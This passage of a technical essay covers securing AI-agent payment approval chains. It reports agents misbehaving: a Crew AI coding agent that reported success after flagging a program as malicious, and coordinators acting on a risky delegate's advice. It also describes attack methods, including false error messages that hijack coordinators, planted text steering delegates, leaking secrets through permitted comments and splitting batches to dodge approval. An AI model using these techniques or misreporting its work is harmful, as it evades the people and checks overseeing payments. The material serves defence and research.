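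The new list takes effect after the merge, so someone could get an edit that removes an owner past an inattentive reviewer, then submit a change that owner would have stopped. GitHub therefore advises projects to name an owner for the CODEOWNERS file itself. A payment policy likewise needs designated approvers for any change to its approver lists or thresholds.

Some of GitHub's other choices would be risky in a payment system.

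| How CODEOWNERS works | What would happen with payments |
|---|---|
| Approval from any one listed owner is enough | Listing the controller and the treasury officer would require only one of them |
| The last matching line takes precedence | A broad rule added at the end would override a strict one above it |
| GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax | A typing error could remove the treasury officer |
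| GitHub doesn't load a file of more than 3 MB | The chain would have no list of reviewers to ask |
| A line may leave the owner blank | Anyone with ordinary access could approve |

GitHub highlights syntax errors when someone views the file, so errors can go unnoticed if nobody opens it. A payment chain should fail closed, refusing every request until someone repairs the policy.

GitLab has fixed several flaws that let users change the required approvals. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7487* (2026) describes one that, under certain conditions, let someone proposing a change reset its approval rules and so control its approval route. According to MITRE's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key in GitLab* (2026), another flaw let a user with a developer's permissions remove the rules that required code owners' approval. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6883* (2026) covers a third, in which old policy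 records that GitLab had failed to clean up let users bypass approval requirements. Its severity score is only 2.6 out of 10, but it shows why a router must check which version of the policy is in force.

INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4379* (2023) describes an older flaw, with a severity score of 7.5, in which GitLab kept a code owner's approval after someone changed the target branch. A developer could get a change approved for an experimental branch, then point it at the live product. The target branch is an input to the routing function, so changing it should have cancelled the approval and produced a new list of reviewers.

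### The executor's final check

A component that bypasses the router, or a router with a fault of its own, could still hand the executor an incomplete set of approvals. The executor should therefore work out the required approvals again immediately before it pays:

1. Read the payment that is about to run and look up its facts in the system of record. Refuse if any fact is missing.
2. Load the policy now in force and compute the required approvals. Refuse if the policy doesn't load or no rule matches.
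3. Verify that each approval is authentic, belongs to this payment and comes from someone who may approve at that hop. Refuse if any required approval fails or if any reviewer has rejected the payment.
4. Check that all the required approvals are present and in the right order. Ignore approvals from added hops.
5. Use up the approvals and send the payment.

In all four diversions, the executor finds the controller's approval but not the treasury officer's, and refuses to pay. For the split payments, this depends on using the totals in step 1.

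The executor must fetch the facts and the policy itself. If the router supplies them, the second calculation will only repeat the first one's mistake. The request mustn't specify the policy version either, or an agent could ask for an old, lenient one. If the company tightens its policy while a payment is waiting, the payment goes back for any approval it now lacks. These checks don't protect against an attacker who can edit both the policy and the system of record. The calculation is fast, taking 36 microseconds in Kodathala and colleagues' system.

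The executor must also be able to verify the approvals without trusting the router. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, the internet standards body, describes signed receipts that an executor could check offline to confirm that an authorised person approved a specific action and that the approval hasn't already been used. An offline check couldn't show whether the treasury officer had since withdrawn the approval, so the executor would still have to check that online.

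### Linking each hop to the one before

The order of the approvals is easier to verify if each record contains a hash of the previous one. Starting from the request and the policy version, the chain computes:

h₀ = H(request ‖ policy version)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ hop ‖ approver ‖ decision)

Here hᵢ is the hash of the i-th approval record, and the i-th reviewer's signature covers it. The controller's record contains h₀ and has the hash h₁. The treasury officer's record contains h₁ and has the hash h₂. The table shows what happens if someone tampers with the finished chain.

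| Change | Do the hashes still link? | What the executor concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the controller's record | No, the officer's record refers to a missing h₁ | Refuse |
| Insert a pre-check between the two | No, the officer's record refers to h₁, not to the pre-check | Refuse |
| Swap the two records | No | Refuse |
| Remove the officer's record | Yes | Refuse, because a required approval is missing |
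| Add a pre-check at the end | Yes | Ignore the pre-check |

In the last two cases the links are intact and only the recomputed list of requirements protects the payment, so the executor needs both checks. A pre-check before the treasury officer's decision would also link correctly and be visible in the chain, but it wouldn't count as a required approval.

Hashes alone don't stop someone who can rewrite every record, because anyone can compute a hash. The reviewers' signatures do, as long as the attacker doesn't have the signing keys. A keyed hash can protect the whole sequence in a similar way, and Kodathala and colleagues use one for their log. The links don't show that a reviewer had the right to decide, so the executor has to check that against the policy.

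### Fixed and adaptive routes

A fixed route sends every request of one kind through the same steps, while an adaptive route chooses steps using information from the current run. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, also distinguishes choosing among permitted steps from changing who is eligible to receive a task. For approvals, changing eligibility is much riskier because it can create a route that nobody has reviewed.

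Fixed routes are useful mainly because people can list them all and test each one. They also give an attacker fewer inputs to manipulate. Their weakness is that they treat different requests the same way. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns that uniform oversight either slows down routine work or lets serious decisions through unchecked. It recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility into those the agent may take alone, those it must report and those that need approval.

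Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe an adaptive system in a business with 85 software tools. Each tool has a base risk score from 0 (low) to 3 (critical). The system adds a point for factors such as a batch of more than five items, more than ten affected records or an irreversible action. It subtracts a point if the action affects only one record, and another if it stays within the user's own store. A final score of 2 or more requires approval. In four weeks, the system handled 1,247 calls that changed data and escalated 23 of them (1.84 percent) unnecessarily.

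That is a low rate of wasted reviews, but it doesn't measure how many risky calls the system let through. Splitting up a batch can also avoid approval. Creating 50 low-risk records in one batch scores 2 and needs approval, but creating them one at a time scores 0 each time and doesn't. The score also doesn't account for the amount of money involved. A payment tool with a high base risk of 2 would gain a point because the payment is irreversible, then lose two because it affects one record in the user's own store. The $48,000 payment would therefore score 1 and go ahead without approval, unless a developer had separately marked the tool as always needing it.

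Other adaptive systems use the agent's own confidence to decide when to escalate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Agent Framework supports escalation when confidence falls below a threshold. This may catch real uncertainty, but an agent that has accepted a false invoice as genuine has no reason to be unsure.

For the same reason, agreement among several agents is weaker evidence than it seems. Krishnamaneni modelled nine AI workers that vote on a question and a more accurate verifier that checks about a quarter of the votes. The workers normally have a 20 percent error rate, but in one case in ten they share bad evidence and are wrong much more often.

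| Workers' error rate with bad evidence | Final error when checking close votes | Final error when checking at random |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.93% | 9.06% |
| 90% | 9.98% | 9.41% |

Checking close votes is the better policy until the shared evidence misleads the workers enough that they agree on the wrong answer. At 90 percent, ranking the checks by how much error each is expected to remove cuts the final error to 6.73 percent, and that method checks unanimous votes first. These results are calculated from a simple model, not measured on real agents, but they suggest that a chain that calls a person only when its agents disagree could miss a falsified invoice that all of them had read.

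The two approaches can work together if the fixed route sets the minimum approvals and the adaptive part can only add to them. The $48,000 payment would always need the controller and the treasury officer, and the adaptive part could add a third reviewer for an unfamiliar bank account or an odd hour. A mistake in the adaptive part could then delay a payment but not remove a required approval.

This arrangement doesn't reduce the number of routine reviews, so a company may want to allow standing approvals for small purchases. AWS advises limiting each one to a specific command, resource or set of parameters, and making it easy to revoke. A standing approval for printer paper from one supplier, up to $500 a month, would cover the $480 order. One for "supplier payments" with no limit would let every supplier payment skip review.

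## Delegated agents and the authority they carry

The accounts agent can hand parts of the work on an invoice to other agents. It might ask one to read the document, another to look up the supplier and a third to submit the payment for approval. These are delegated agents, or delegates, and the accounts agent is their coordinator. The coordinator passes on some of its authority with each task, and then relies on what the delegate reports.

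### Why a delegate's report can steer the next step

A coordinator usually works in a loop. It picks a delegate, sends an instruction, reads the reply and chooses the next step. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of information in the reply. Data is the content the user wanted, such as the text of an invoice. Metadata, such as error messages and progress reports, describes how the work went. Coordinators are useful largely because they react to metadata. If a supplier lookup fails, the coordinator can try another agent or database.

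Both kinds of information arrive as text, which the delegate may have taken from a document an outsider wrote. If the document contains a false error message, the delegate may pass it on as its own report. The coordinator trusts the delegate, so it tries to fix an error that never happened. Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking. The delegate is a confused deputy, and its report makes the outsider's request look like the result of honest work.

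In a laboratory, the researchers tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They tried three of AutoGen's methods for deciding which agent acts next. In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page that contained a false error. The researchers used two wordings of the request and three styles of error, and ran each combination ten times. An attack succeeded if the system then ran a program that would have given an outsider control of the computer.

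| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, coordinator with a task ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% |
| AutoGen, coordinator without a ledger | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% |

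The last column averages the figures for each model. The paper gives a lower range, 45 to 64 percent, mainly because its AutoGen averages for web pages and local files seem to be swapped.

Three older styles of prompt injection had success rates of 0 or 1 percent wherever the researchers tried them on the same systems. The false status report therefore seems to have exploited a weakness that resistance to ordinary injection didn't cover.

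Putting the agents in a fixed order didn't help either, because each agent still reads what the previous one wrote. A fixed approval route is safer only because ordinary code checks the approvals at the end, and the wording of a report can't influence that check.

The systems also could not rely on one cautious agent. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but it reported success to the coordinator, which then told it to run the program. No component outside the models checked whether the user's request allowed that step.

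The four models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. In 2026, Triedman, Jha, Shmatikov and another co-author published work on breaking and repairing defences against control-flow hijacking. I haven't seen evidence that better models remove the problem, and in a 2026 experiment discussed below, newer coordinators often acted on a risky delegate's advice.

### Requirements that weaken on the way

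A handover can go wrong without an attacker. Suppose an agent correctly notes that the treasury officer must approve the $48,000 payment before it goes out. The next agent summarises this as "treasury approval is outstanding but should follow shortly", omitting the condition that the payment must wait for approval. A third agent reads the summary as a progress update and requests the payment.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested handovers using invented office tasks in which an action had a prerequisite, such as a security review before sharing a document. A reviewer with the full record identified the missing requirement, a separate model call wrote the handover, and an executing agent chose an action without seeing the full policy. The reviewer was right in all 1,296 episodes of the main test, which covered six model configurations.

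| How the handover treated the requirement | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it over unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened it but kept the record's structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cited a similar past case as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Folded it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described the action as low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left it for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
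| Summarised it through several simulated handovers | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated summaries damaged the requirement most, but leaving it for the next agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions. A safe final action is therefore weak evidence that the handover was sound.

The researchers then took 64 handovers, most of them damaged, and replayed each through two versions of the executing agent. Without a repair, the agent chose a forbidden action 85.2 percent of the time. That rate fell to zero when they restored four facts: that the action was blocked, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do in the meantime. The explicit block mattered most. In a related test, stating only the block also brought forbidden actions to zero, while stating only the missing requirement left them at 73.4 percent.

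Telling the executing agent to check for authorisation also helped, cutting forbidden actions to 1.6 percent. But it didn't change the handover record, so another agent reading that record could still make the mistake.

These rates don't show how often company agents lose requirements, because Sun and colleagues chose framings likely to weaken them, and the executing agent had basic instructions not to let mere caveats stop it. Still, the procedure they labelled a normal handover weakened the requirement in all 48 of its episodes. In a payment chain, the list of required approvals should be passed along as a structured record that agents can't rewrite. Combined with the executor's final check, this record prevents a poor summary from removing the treasury officer from the chain, though the summary can still confuse an agent.

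### Trusting an agent for its label

A coordinator also has to decide which delegate to believe. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how a delegate's label affects that choice. Its benchmark, TrustFork, gives a coordinator four delegates, three that work for the user and one with a risky goal. The coordinator can't change files itself, so it has to authorise a delegate to do so.

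The researchers varied the labels the coordinator saw. A label could show a delegate's model, whether it was a top or cheaper version, or whether it came from the coordinator's own model family. They tested eight coordinators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, each under up to three harnesses (the software that runs the agents and passes messages between them). This gave 16 systems, 1,890 tasks and 27,826 valid runs.

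The coordinators running under the OpenCode harness obtained the risky delegate's answer in 25.9 percent of tasks when family labels were truthful and in 74.6 percent when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which that answer determined what happened rose less, from 18.1 to 25.3 percent. Labels may not explain the whole difference, because in the paper's examples the underlying models changed along with the labels.

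The coordinators also acted on risky answers that another delegate had contradicted, in 72 percent of cases on average and at least 48 percent under every system. Consulting more delegates helped only partly. When all four were consulted and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer answer was available in 84 percent of tasks, but the coordinators followed it in only 25 percent.

Mao and colleagues tried three defences with one coordinator, Minimax-M3. The table shows their harm score at the end of a run, where higher is worse.

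| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove that the labels are genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Require a check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 results across eight measures and three harnesses, making it the most consistent defence. But final harm rose slightly under two harnesses, so hiding labels isn't a dependable way to prevent damage. Proving the labels genuine increased harm under all three. Mao and colleagues explain that proof makes a label more persuasive, though it shows nothing about the delegate's goal.

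A company still needs to know which agent did what, but it shouldn't base an agent's permissions on a name such as "treasury agent".

### Passing on less authority

It is safer to assume that some delegates will be wrong or compromised and to limit what they can do. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces authority at each handover. Every grant records its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations, where that data may go, how many further handovers it allows and whether anyone has revoked it.

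If P is the coordinator's grant and C is the one it wants to give a delegate, the rule is:

C is allowed ⇔ (C.purpose is within P.purpose) ∧ (C.data ⊆ P.data) ∧ (C.operations ⊆ P.operations) ∧ (C.destinations ⊆ P.destinations) ∧ (C.depth < P.depth)

P must also be active and have a depth above zero, where depth is the number of handovers left. A coordinator that can't send data to an outside address can't create a delegate that can.

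A separate program, called a reference monitor, applies this rule. It also checks every later action against the delegate's grant, and refuses the action if anyone has revoked that grant or an earlier one in the chain. Like the fixed routing rules, the monitor is ordinary code that planted text can't influence. It protects only actions that pass through it, so a delegate that can open its own network connection can bypass it.

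Narrowing each delegate's grant separately doesn't enforce a limit they share. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent allowed to buy one item passes the job to two delegates, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their grants, but together they buy two. The delegates have to reserve their purchases against one shared total, as with simultaneous payments.

Restrictions can also disappear when software turns a policy into a credential. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, but the system issues a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks that permission correctly but can't enforce the user's limits, because the permission doesn't include them. The equivalent mistake here would be to turn "submit payment 4471" into "submit payments".

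### Tokens that name the person and the agent

When a delegated agent calls another service, it needs a credential that shows whom it represents and what it may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to obtain one. It distinguishes impersonation, in which the token identifies only the original person, from delegation, in which the token also identifies the agent acting for them. Delegation suits approval chains better because a record naming only the person would hide the agent's part.

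Suppose an accounts clerk started the job and the accounts agent hands it to a submission agent. The exchange could run as follows:

1. The submission agent sends the authorisation server a token representing the clerk and another representing itself.
2. The server authenticates the agent and validates both tokens. The clerk's token can include a field, called may_act, that lists who may act for the clerk.
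3. The server issues a new token with the clerk as its subject and the submission agent as the current actor. It can list the accounts agent as an earlier actor.
4. The receiving service decides what to allow from the token's main fields and the current actor.

RFC 8693 forbids services to use the earlier actors listed in a token for access decisions, because they are included for information only. But to enforce the rule that nobody may approve a payment they requested, the workflow needs a record of everyone who had a part in the request. It should save those names itself when the job starts rather than read them from the token later.

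Several 2026 drafts propose ways to make the history more useful. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes six ways to preserve and check the path a request took. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent who is acting for whom.

Token exchange also leaves the scope of the new permission largely to the server. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) is stricter. The draft describes a signed token for one job inside one organisation's systems, usually valid for minutes or less. The issuing service must not give the token a wider scope than the credential it came from, and must refuse the request if it can't determine that credential's scope. Programs pass the token along unchanged. If a program requests a replacement, the issuing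 service may narrow the permitted actions but not widen them, and must keep the same subject and transaction identifier.

By August 2026, the IETF working group had reached consensus on the draft, but it wasn't yet a standard. The basic design records which program asked for the token. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends it to name the agent in the actor field and whoever the agent represents in the subject field.

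### One delegation of the $48,000 payment

The submission agent's only job is to put payment 4471 forward for approval. Combining the two drafts, its token could contain the following.

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The accounts clerk | Identifies the person behind the job |
| Actor | The submission agent | Identifies the agent now acting |
| Audience | The company's payment systems | Makes the token invalid elsewhere |
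| Transaction identifier | A unique value | Links the records of the job and helps to detect replay |
| Scope | Submit a payment for approval | Excludes approving, paying and changing policy |
| Transaction details | Payment 4471, the supplier's bank account, $48,000 | Fixes what the agent may submit |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | Limits the use of a stolen token |

The service that issues the token should read the transaction details from the company's records. If it copies them from the agent, it could put a valid signature on the wrong amount.

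Now suppose the submission agent has read planted text and tries to go beyond its job.

| What the agent tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Submit payment 4471 for $48,000 | Allow | The scope and details match |
| Submit it as $9,600 | Refuse | The amount differs from the signed details |
| Approve the payment | Refuse | The scope doesn't include approval |
| Replace the treasury officer with an operations manager | Refuse | The scope doesn't include changes to the route |
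| Obtain a token that can edit the approver list | Refuse | A replacement can't widen the scope |

The router chooses the approver, and the agent can't change that choice because it isn't part of what the agent submits. A comment such as "send this to operations" therefore has no effect.

This protection depends on how the company builds the approval service. If the service accepted an approver's name as part of a submission, permission to submit would include permission to choose the approver, and the token would offer no protection.

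If a treasury officer takes a day to answer, the token will expire long before the answer arrives. This is an advantage because no usable credential sits in the queue overnight. The workflow should request a new token once the officer answers, because the draft doesn't allow the issuing service to replace an expired one.

### Taking authority back

Suppose the clerk notices that the invoice is a duplicate and cancels the job. Under RFC 8693, cancelling the clerk's original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens obtained from it. A transaction token from the cancelled job could also work for up to five more minutes, because the draft only requires the receiving service to check the token's signature, audience and expiry time.

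DelegateGuard closes this gap by checking the whole chain of grants before each action. Revoking the accounts agent's grant also disables the submission agent's grant and any grants derived from it. This catches a delegate that resumes and takes its next task from a queue after someone has cancelled the job. The drawback is that the monitor must be available for every action, and the approval chain must stop when it isn't.

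Revoking a grant can't undo an action that has already happened. Zhou and Zhang describe a request that times out just before someone revokes the grant behind it. Revocation blocks a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first succeeded. For the $48,000 payment, the workflow should check with the bank whether the payment went through, and keep the money reserved until the bank replies.

### What DelegateGuard stops and what it can't

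Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks from five office workflows. Each used planted text to try to make a delegate send data outside, give another agent extra authority or act after its grant had ended. The program DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. The researchers acknowledge that this mainly shows that the program follows its own rules, because every attack broke one of them.

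The tests with language models are more informative. Two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every proposal. In a longer test, where agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in nine with it. All 45 legitimate runs finished their task.

The researchers also designed 26 harder attacks, most of which stayed within the authority the delegate already had.

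| Control | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| List of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |
| Block any message containing the secret | 0 | 4 |

DelegateGuard did no better on this test than a simple list of permitted destinations. In ten other cases, a delegate acted after cancellation or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard refused all ten, while the list allowed them.

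The three remaining leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the delegate's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. A compromised delegate could put the secret in the comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no permission check of this kind can prevent such a leak. The check looks at the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but not at what the message contains or how long it is:

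decision = Check(holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination, chain)

The check decides from those six inputs alone, so replacing the text of an allowed, harmless comment with a secret doesn't change the decision if the inputs stay the same. A delegate that may write where outsiders can read can therefore leak a secret in a permitted message. Data labels help only if a trusted component attaches them. In some of the attacks, the delegate itself declared that its message contained no sensitive data.

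The initial grant matters just as much. When the researchers added one outside address to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded because the monitor correctly enforced a grant that was too broad.

In the payment example, the risky destination is the supplier. Companies often send a note with a payment to identify the invoice. If a delegate may write that note freely, the note could include another supplier's prices and still pass every permission check. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining permissions with rules for releasing data and a monitor that reads the content. A simpler option for a payment note is to have the executor fill in the invoice number, date and amount from the company's records, and to give the delegate no free text field.

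## Tying an approval to one exact action

Narrow permissions for delegates don't help if the payment changes after people have approved it. Suppose the controller and the treasury officer both approve $48,000 for the supplier, and the account number changes while the payment waits in a queue. The money goes to the wrong account even though both replies were genuine, matched the right request and came from people with the authority to decide.

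A separate channel can keep a compromised agent from producing an approval. Kodathala and colleagues also require the approver to sign the exact action that runs.

### From a payment to a digest

Approvers sign an action digest, a cryptographic hash of the complete action. The process has six steps:

1. A trusted server writes the payment in one standard form.
2. It hashes that form to get the digest, and stores both.
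3. It builds an approval card from the stored form and shows it to the reviewer.
4. The reviewer's device signs the digest.
5. The executor verifies the signature, confirms that the approval is unused and marks it as used, all in one indivisible operation.
6. The executor sends the stored payment and ignores any new version from the agent.

The standard form is necessary because software can write the same payment in many ways. JSON, a common text format for structured data, allows fields in any order and extra spaces between them, and either difference would change the hash. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define one way to write each JSON object. Software sorts the field names, removes the spaces between fields and follows fixed rules for numbers and characters. Payment 4471 could then look like this:

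```
{"account":"20481735","amount":"48000.00","currency":"USD","payment":"4471"}
```

The amount is in quotation marks because JCS rounds numbers to the precision of ordinary floating-point arithmetic. In an example from the specification, 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing longer or more precise numbers as text. But JCS treats "48000" and "48000.00" as different texts even though they mean the same amount, so the company also has to use a fixed number of decimal places.

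If a is the payment that the approvers saw and a′ is the one about to run, the rule is:

h = SHA-256(JCS(a))

execute a′ ⇔ (SHA-256(JCS(a′)) = h) ∧ (every required approver signed h) ∧ (the approvals are unused) ∧ (now < expiry)

A toy hash, simple enough to check on a calculator, shows what happens when the payee changes. It joins the account number and the dollar amount into one number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the digest. The approved payment gives 2048173548000, with a digest of 48. Changing the last digit of the account number gives 2048173648000, with a digest of 41. The digests differ, so the executor refuses to pay.

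The toy hash would be useless against an attacker, because about one account number in 97 gives the same remainder. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same output. The table shows how the real rule would treat several versions of the payment.

| Payment presented to the executor | Digest matches? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same fields in another order, with extra spaces | Yes | Pay |
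| A different supplier's account | No | Refuse |
| $84,000 instead of $48,000 | No | Refuse |
| "48000" instead of "48000.00" | No | Refuse, although the amount is equal |
| The same payment again after it has run | Yes | Refuse, because the approvals are used |

Refusing "48000" is inconvenient but safe. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has a similar problem. Kodathala and colleagues found that it writes decimal numbers in Python's style instead of following JCS, so three of five sample numbers would produce a different digest in a checker written in another language. The mismatch would block a legitimate action but wouldn't let a false one through.

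The signature should also cover the circumstances of the approval. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes that each approver sign the action's hash together with the exact policy version, the service that will check the approval, an expiry time and a fresh random value. The approvals for one attempt also share a random identifier, so if the company cancels a payment on Monday and starts again on Tuesday, nobody can combine the controller's approval from Monday with the treasury officer's from Tuesday.

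Action digests have no settled standard. In an August 2026 draft, Schrock warns that the draft's hash may not equal another protocol's digest for the same action. *The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026), from the same month, proposes a different value, which links a person's authorisation to later records of the attempt to carry out the action. A company that uses two approval systems can't assume their digests are comparable.

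### Europe's rule for online payments

European payment law has for years had a similar requirement, called dynamic linking. When a bank or other payment provider must use strong authentication for a remote payment, the code that confirms the payment has to be specific to one amount and one payee.

Article 5 of the regulation, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires that the payer know the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, the provider must accept it only for that amount and payee, and changing either must invalidate it. The provider must also protect the displayed information from tampering throughout the process. The preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), does not prescribe a technology but mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible methods.

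The rule doesn't require a hash of the whole payment. In its answer *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, the European Banking Authority says the code may include only part of the payee's account number, or none of it, as long as the provider meets the requirements of Article 5. A provider could meet them by storing the payment details with the code and rejecting any change to those details.

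For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and the payees. That wording doesn't explicitly fix each payee's share, so moving $10,000 from one supplier to another in the same batch might leave the code valid. A digest of the complete batch would catch the change. Agents also take actions that an amount and a payee can't describe, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

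The EU is replacing its payment rules. *Impact of PSD3* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, reported that the final agreed texts came out in April 2026 and included enhanced rules on strong authentication.

### Building the card from the action

A signature on the right digest doesn't help if the approver was shown a different action. This happened in the 2025 theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, where CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* puts the loss at $1.4 billion. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes how attackers compromised the code behind the signing page, so that it showed a legitimate transaction while sending a malicious one to the signers' hardware devices. The signers approved the malicious transaction without checking its full details on those devices. Tying the signatures more tightly to the transaction wouldn't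 have helped, because they were already signatures on the malicious one.

A trusted display is one that trusted code builds from the action itself. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to another address. The agent's description includes only the boss, but a display built from the email's actual fields shows both recipients.

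Their rules for the card deal with several ways in which a display can mislead.

| Rule | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| List every recipient and account in the title | A second recipient sits in a field that the approver doesn't notice |
| Reveal invisible characters and mark any shortening | Part of the action disappears from view |
| Keep names chosen by the agent away from trusted labels | The agent invents a field called "Verified" |
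| Show different values differently | Two different actions produce the same card |
| Mark the agent's explanation as untrusted | The approver decides from a false description |

The card and the signature have to use the same information. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the signed instructions identify a merchant by a fixed ID, but the sample card in its published code shows a name the merchant chose, so two merchants with the same name could look identical to the buyer.

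Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of the card by replaying 609 attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, with simulated approvers.

| Simulated approver and display | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Compares the display with the task; agent's description only | 54% |
| Compares the display with the task; trusted card | 3% |
| Believes the agent's words; trusted card with the agent's explanation | 54% |
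| Believes the agent's words; trusted card without the explanation | 5% |

The card therefore helped only approvers who used it, and removing the agent's explanation protected those who would have believed the agent. These approvers were programs with assumed habits, so the percentages don't predict how often people would be fooled. In a further test, 15 language models acted as approvers, and all of them caught more attacks with the trusted card.

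Showing only the payee and amount, as many payment screens do, stopped fewer attacks than showing the full card. With a different simulated approver and honest descriptions from the agent, 20 percent of attacks succeeded with the short display and 6 percent with the full card. The short display left out details such as an email's subject and text.

When a user approves with a passkey, the phone doesn't show what it signs, so the approval page has to show the details correctly. *Secure Payment Confirmation*, from the web standards body W3C, moves this job to the browser, which shows the payment details for the user's authenticator to sign (W3C, 2023). In 2023, it was available in Chrome and Edge. W3C (2026) published another draft in July, but the specification isn't yet a final standard and covers only payments.

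Schrock's proposal lets the approver sign a hash of the display as well as the action. An auditor can then check that trusted evidence links specific display text to that action. Schrock acknowledges that this can't prove the text reached the screen or that the approver understood it.

### How Agent Step-Up works

Kodathala and colleagues combined these ideas in Agent Step-Up, or ASU, an open-source gateway that sits between an agent and the services it uses. The gateway runs on a separate computer and holds the credentials. For the treasury officer's approval, it would work as follows:

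1. The accounts agent sends payment 4471 to the gateway.
2. The gateway puts the payment in standard form, computes the digest and checks the policy, which can allow the action, deny it or require approval.
3. If the payment needs approval, the gateway stores it and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request.
4. The officer opens the gateway's page on a phone and reads a card built from the stored payment.
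5. The officer approves, and the phone's passkey signs a challenge that contains the digest.
6. The gateway verifies the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
7. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored payment.

If the agent sends different details in the last step, the gateway returns an error and nothing runs. The agent never receives the challenge or the text of the card, so it cannot alter either one on the way to the officer.

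The challenge is:

c = H(JCS({tag, action digest, approval identifier, nonce, grant digest}))

The tag marks the signature as an ASU approval, and the nonce is new for each approval. The gateway hashes these as named fields because joining them into one string can be ambiguous. For example, identifier 44 followed by nonce 71 gives the same text as identifier 447 followed by nonce 1.

ASU also limits each tool's actions to a fixed list of fields, and the gateway refuses a call with any field not on the list. A payment can have only one amount and one currency. Without this rule, a check that added up several amount fields could compute a small total while the payment service used a large value from one of them.

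The grant digest is for a standing approval. An officer who ticks "allow similar" approves later actions, subject to an amount cap, a limit on the number of uses and an expiry date. The recipient and account always stay fixed. The gateway writes the grant and the officer signs it, so the agent can't extend it to another supplier.

In scripted tests, Kodathala and colleagues tried four attacks that act after approval: changing the action, replaying the approval, stretching a grant and swapping a file link. All four succeeded every time against an approval that wasn't tied to the action, and none succeeded against ASU. This result follows almost directly from ASU's design, but the test confirms that the program enforces that design.

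### What the proofs cover

The researchers also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. The model lets the agent choose every request, see everything the gateway returns and send any message it can construct. Tamarin's proofs hold for any number of approvals. Some of them need up to three assumptions:

- The person decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
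- Only the owner of the device can register a person's first passkey.
- The approval page is honest, so the card it shows matches the challenge that the device signs.

| Proved property | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|
| Each approval leads to at most one execution | None of the three |
| The registered device signed the digest of the action that ran | Honest registration |
| Anyone with the public key can check what the device signed | Honest registration |
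| The person approved the action that ran | All three |
| A grant allows only the approved tool and recipient, up to the approved amount | All three |

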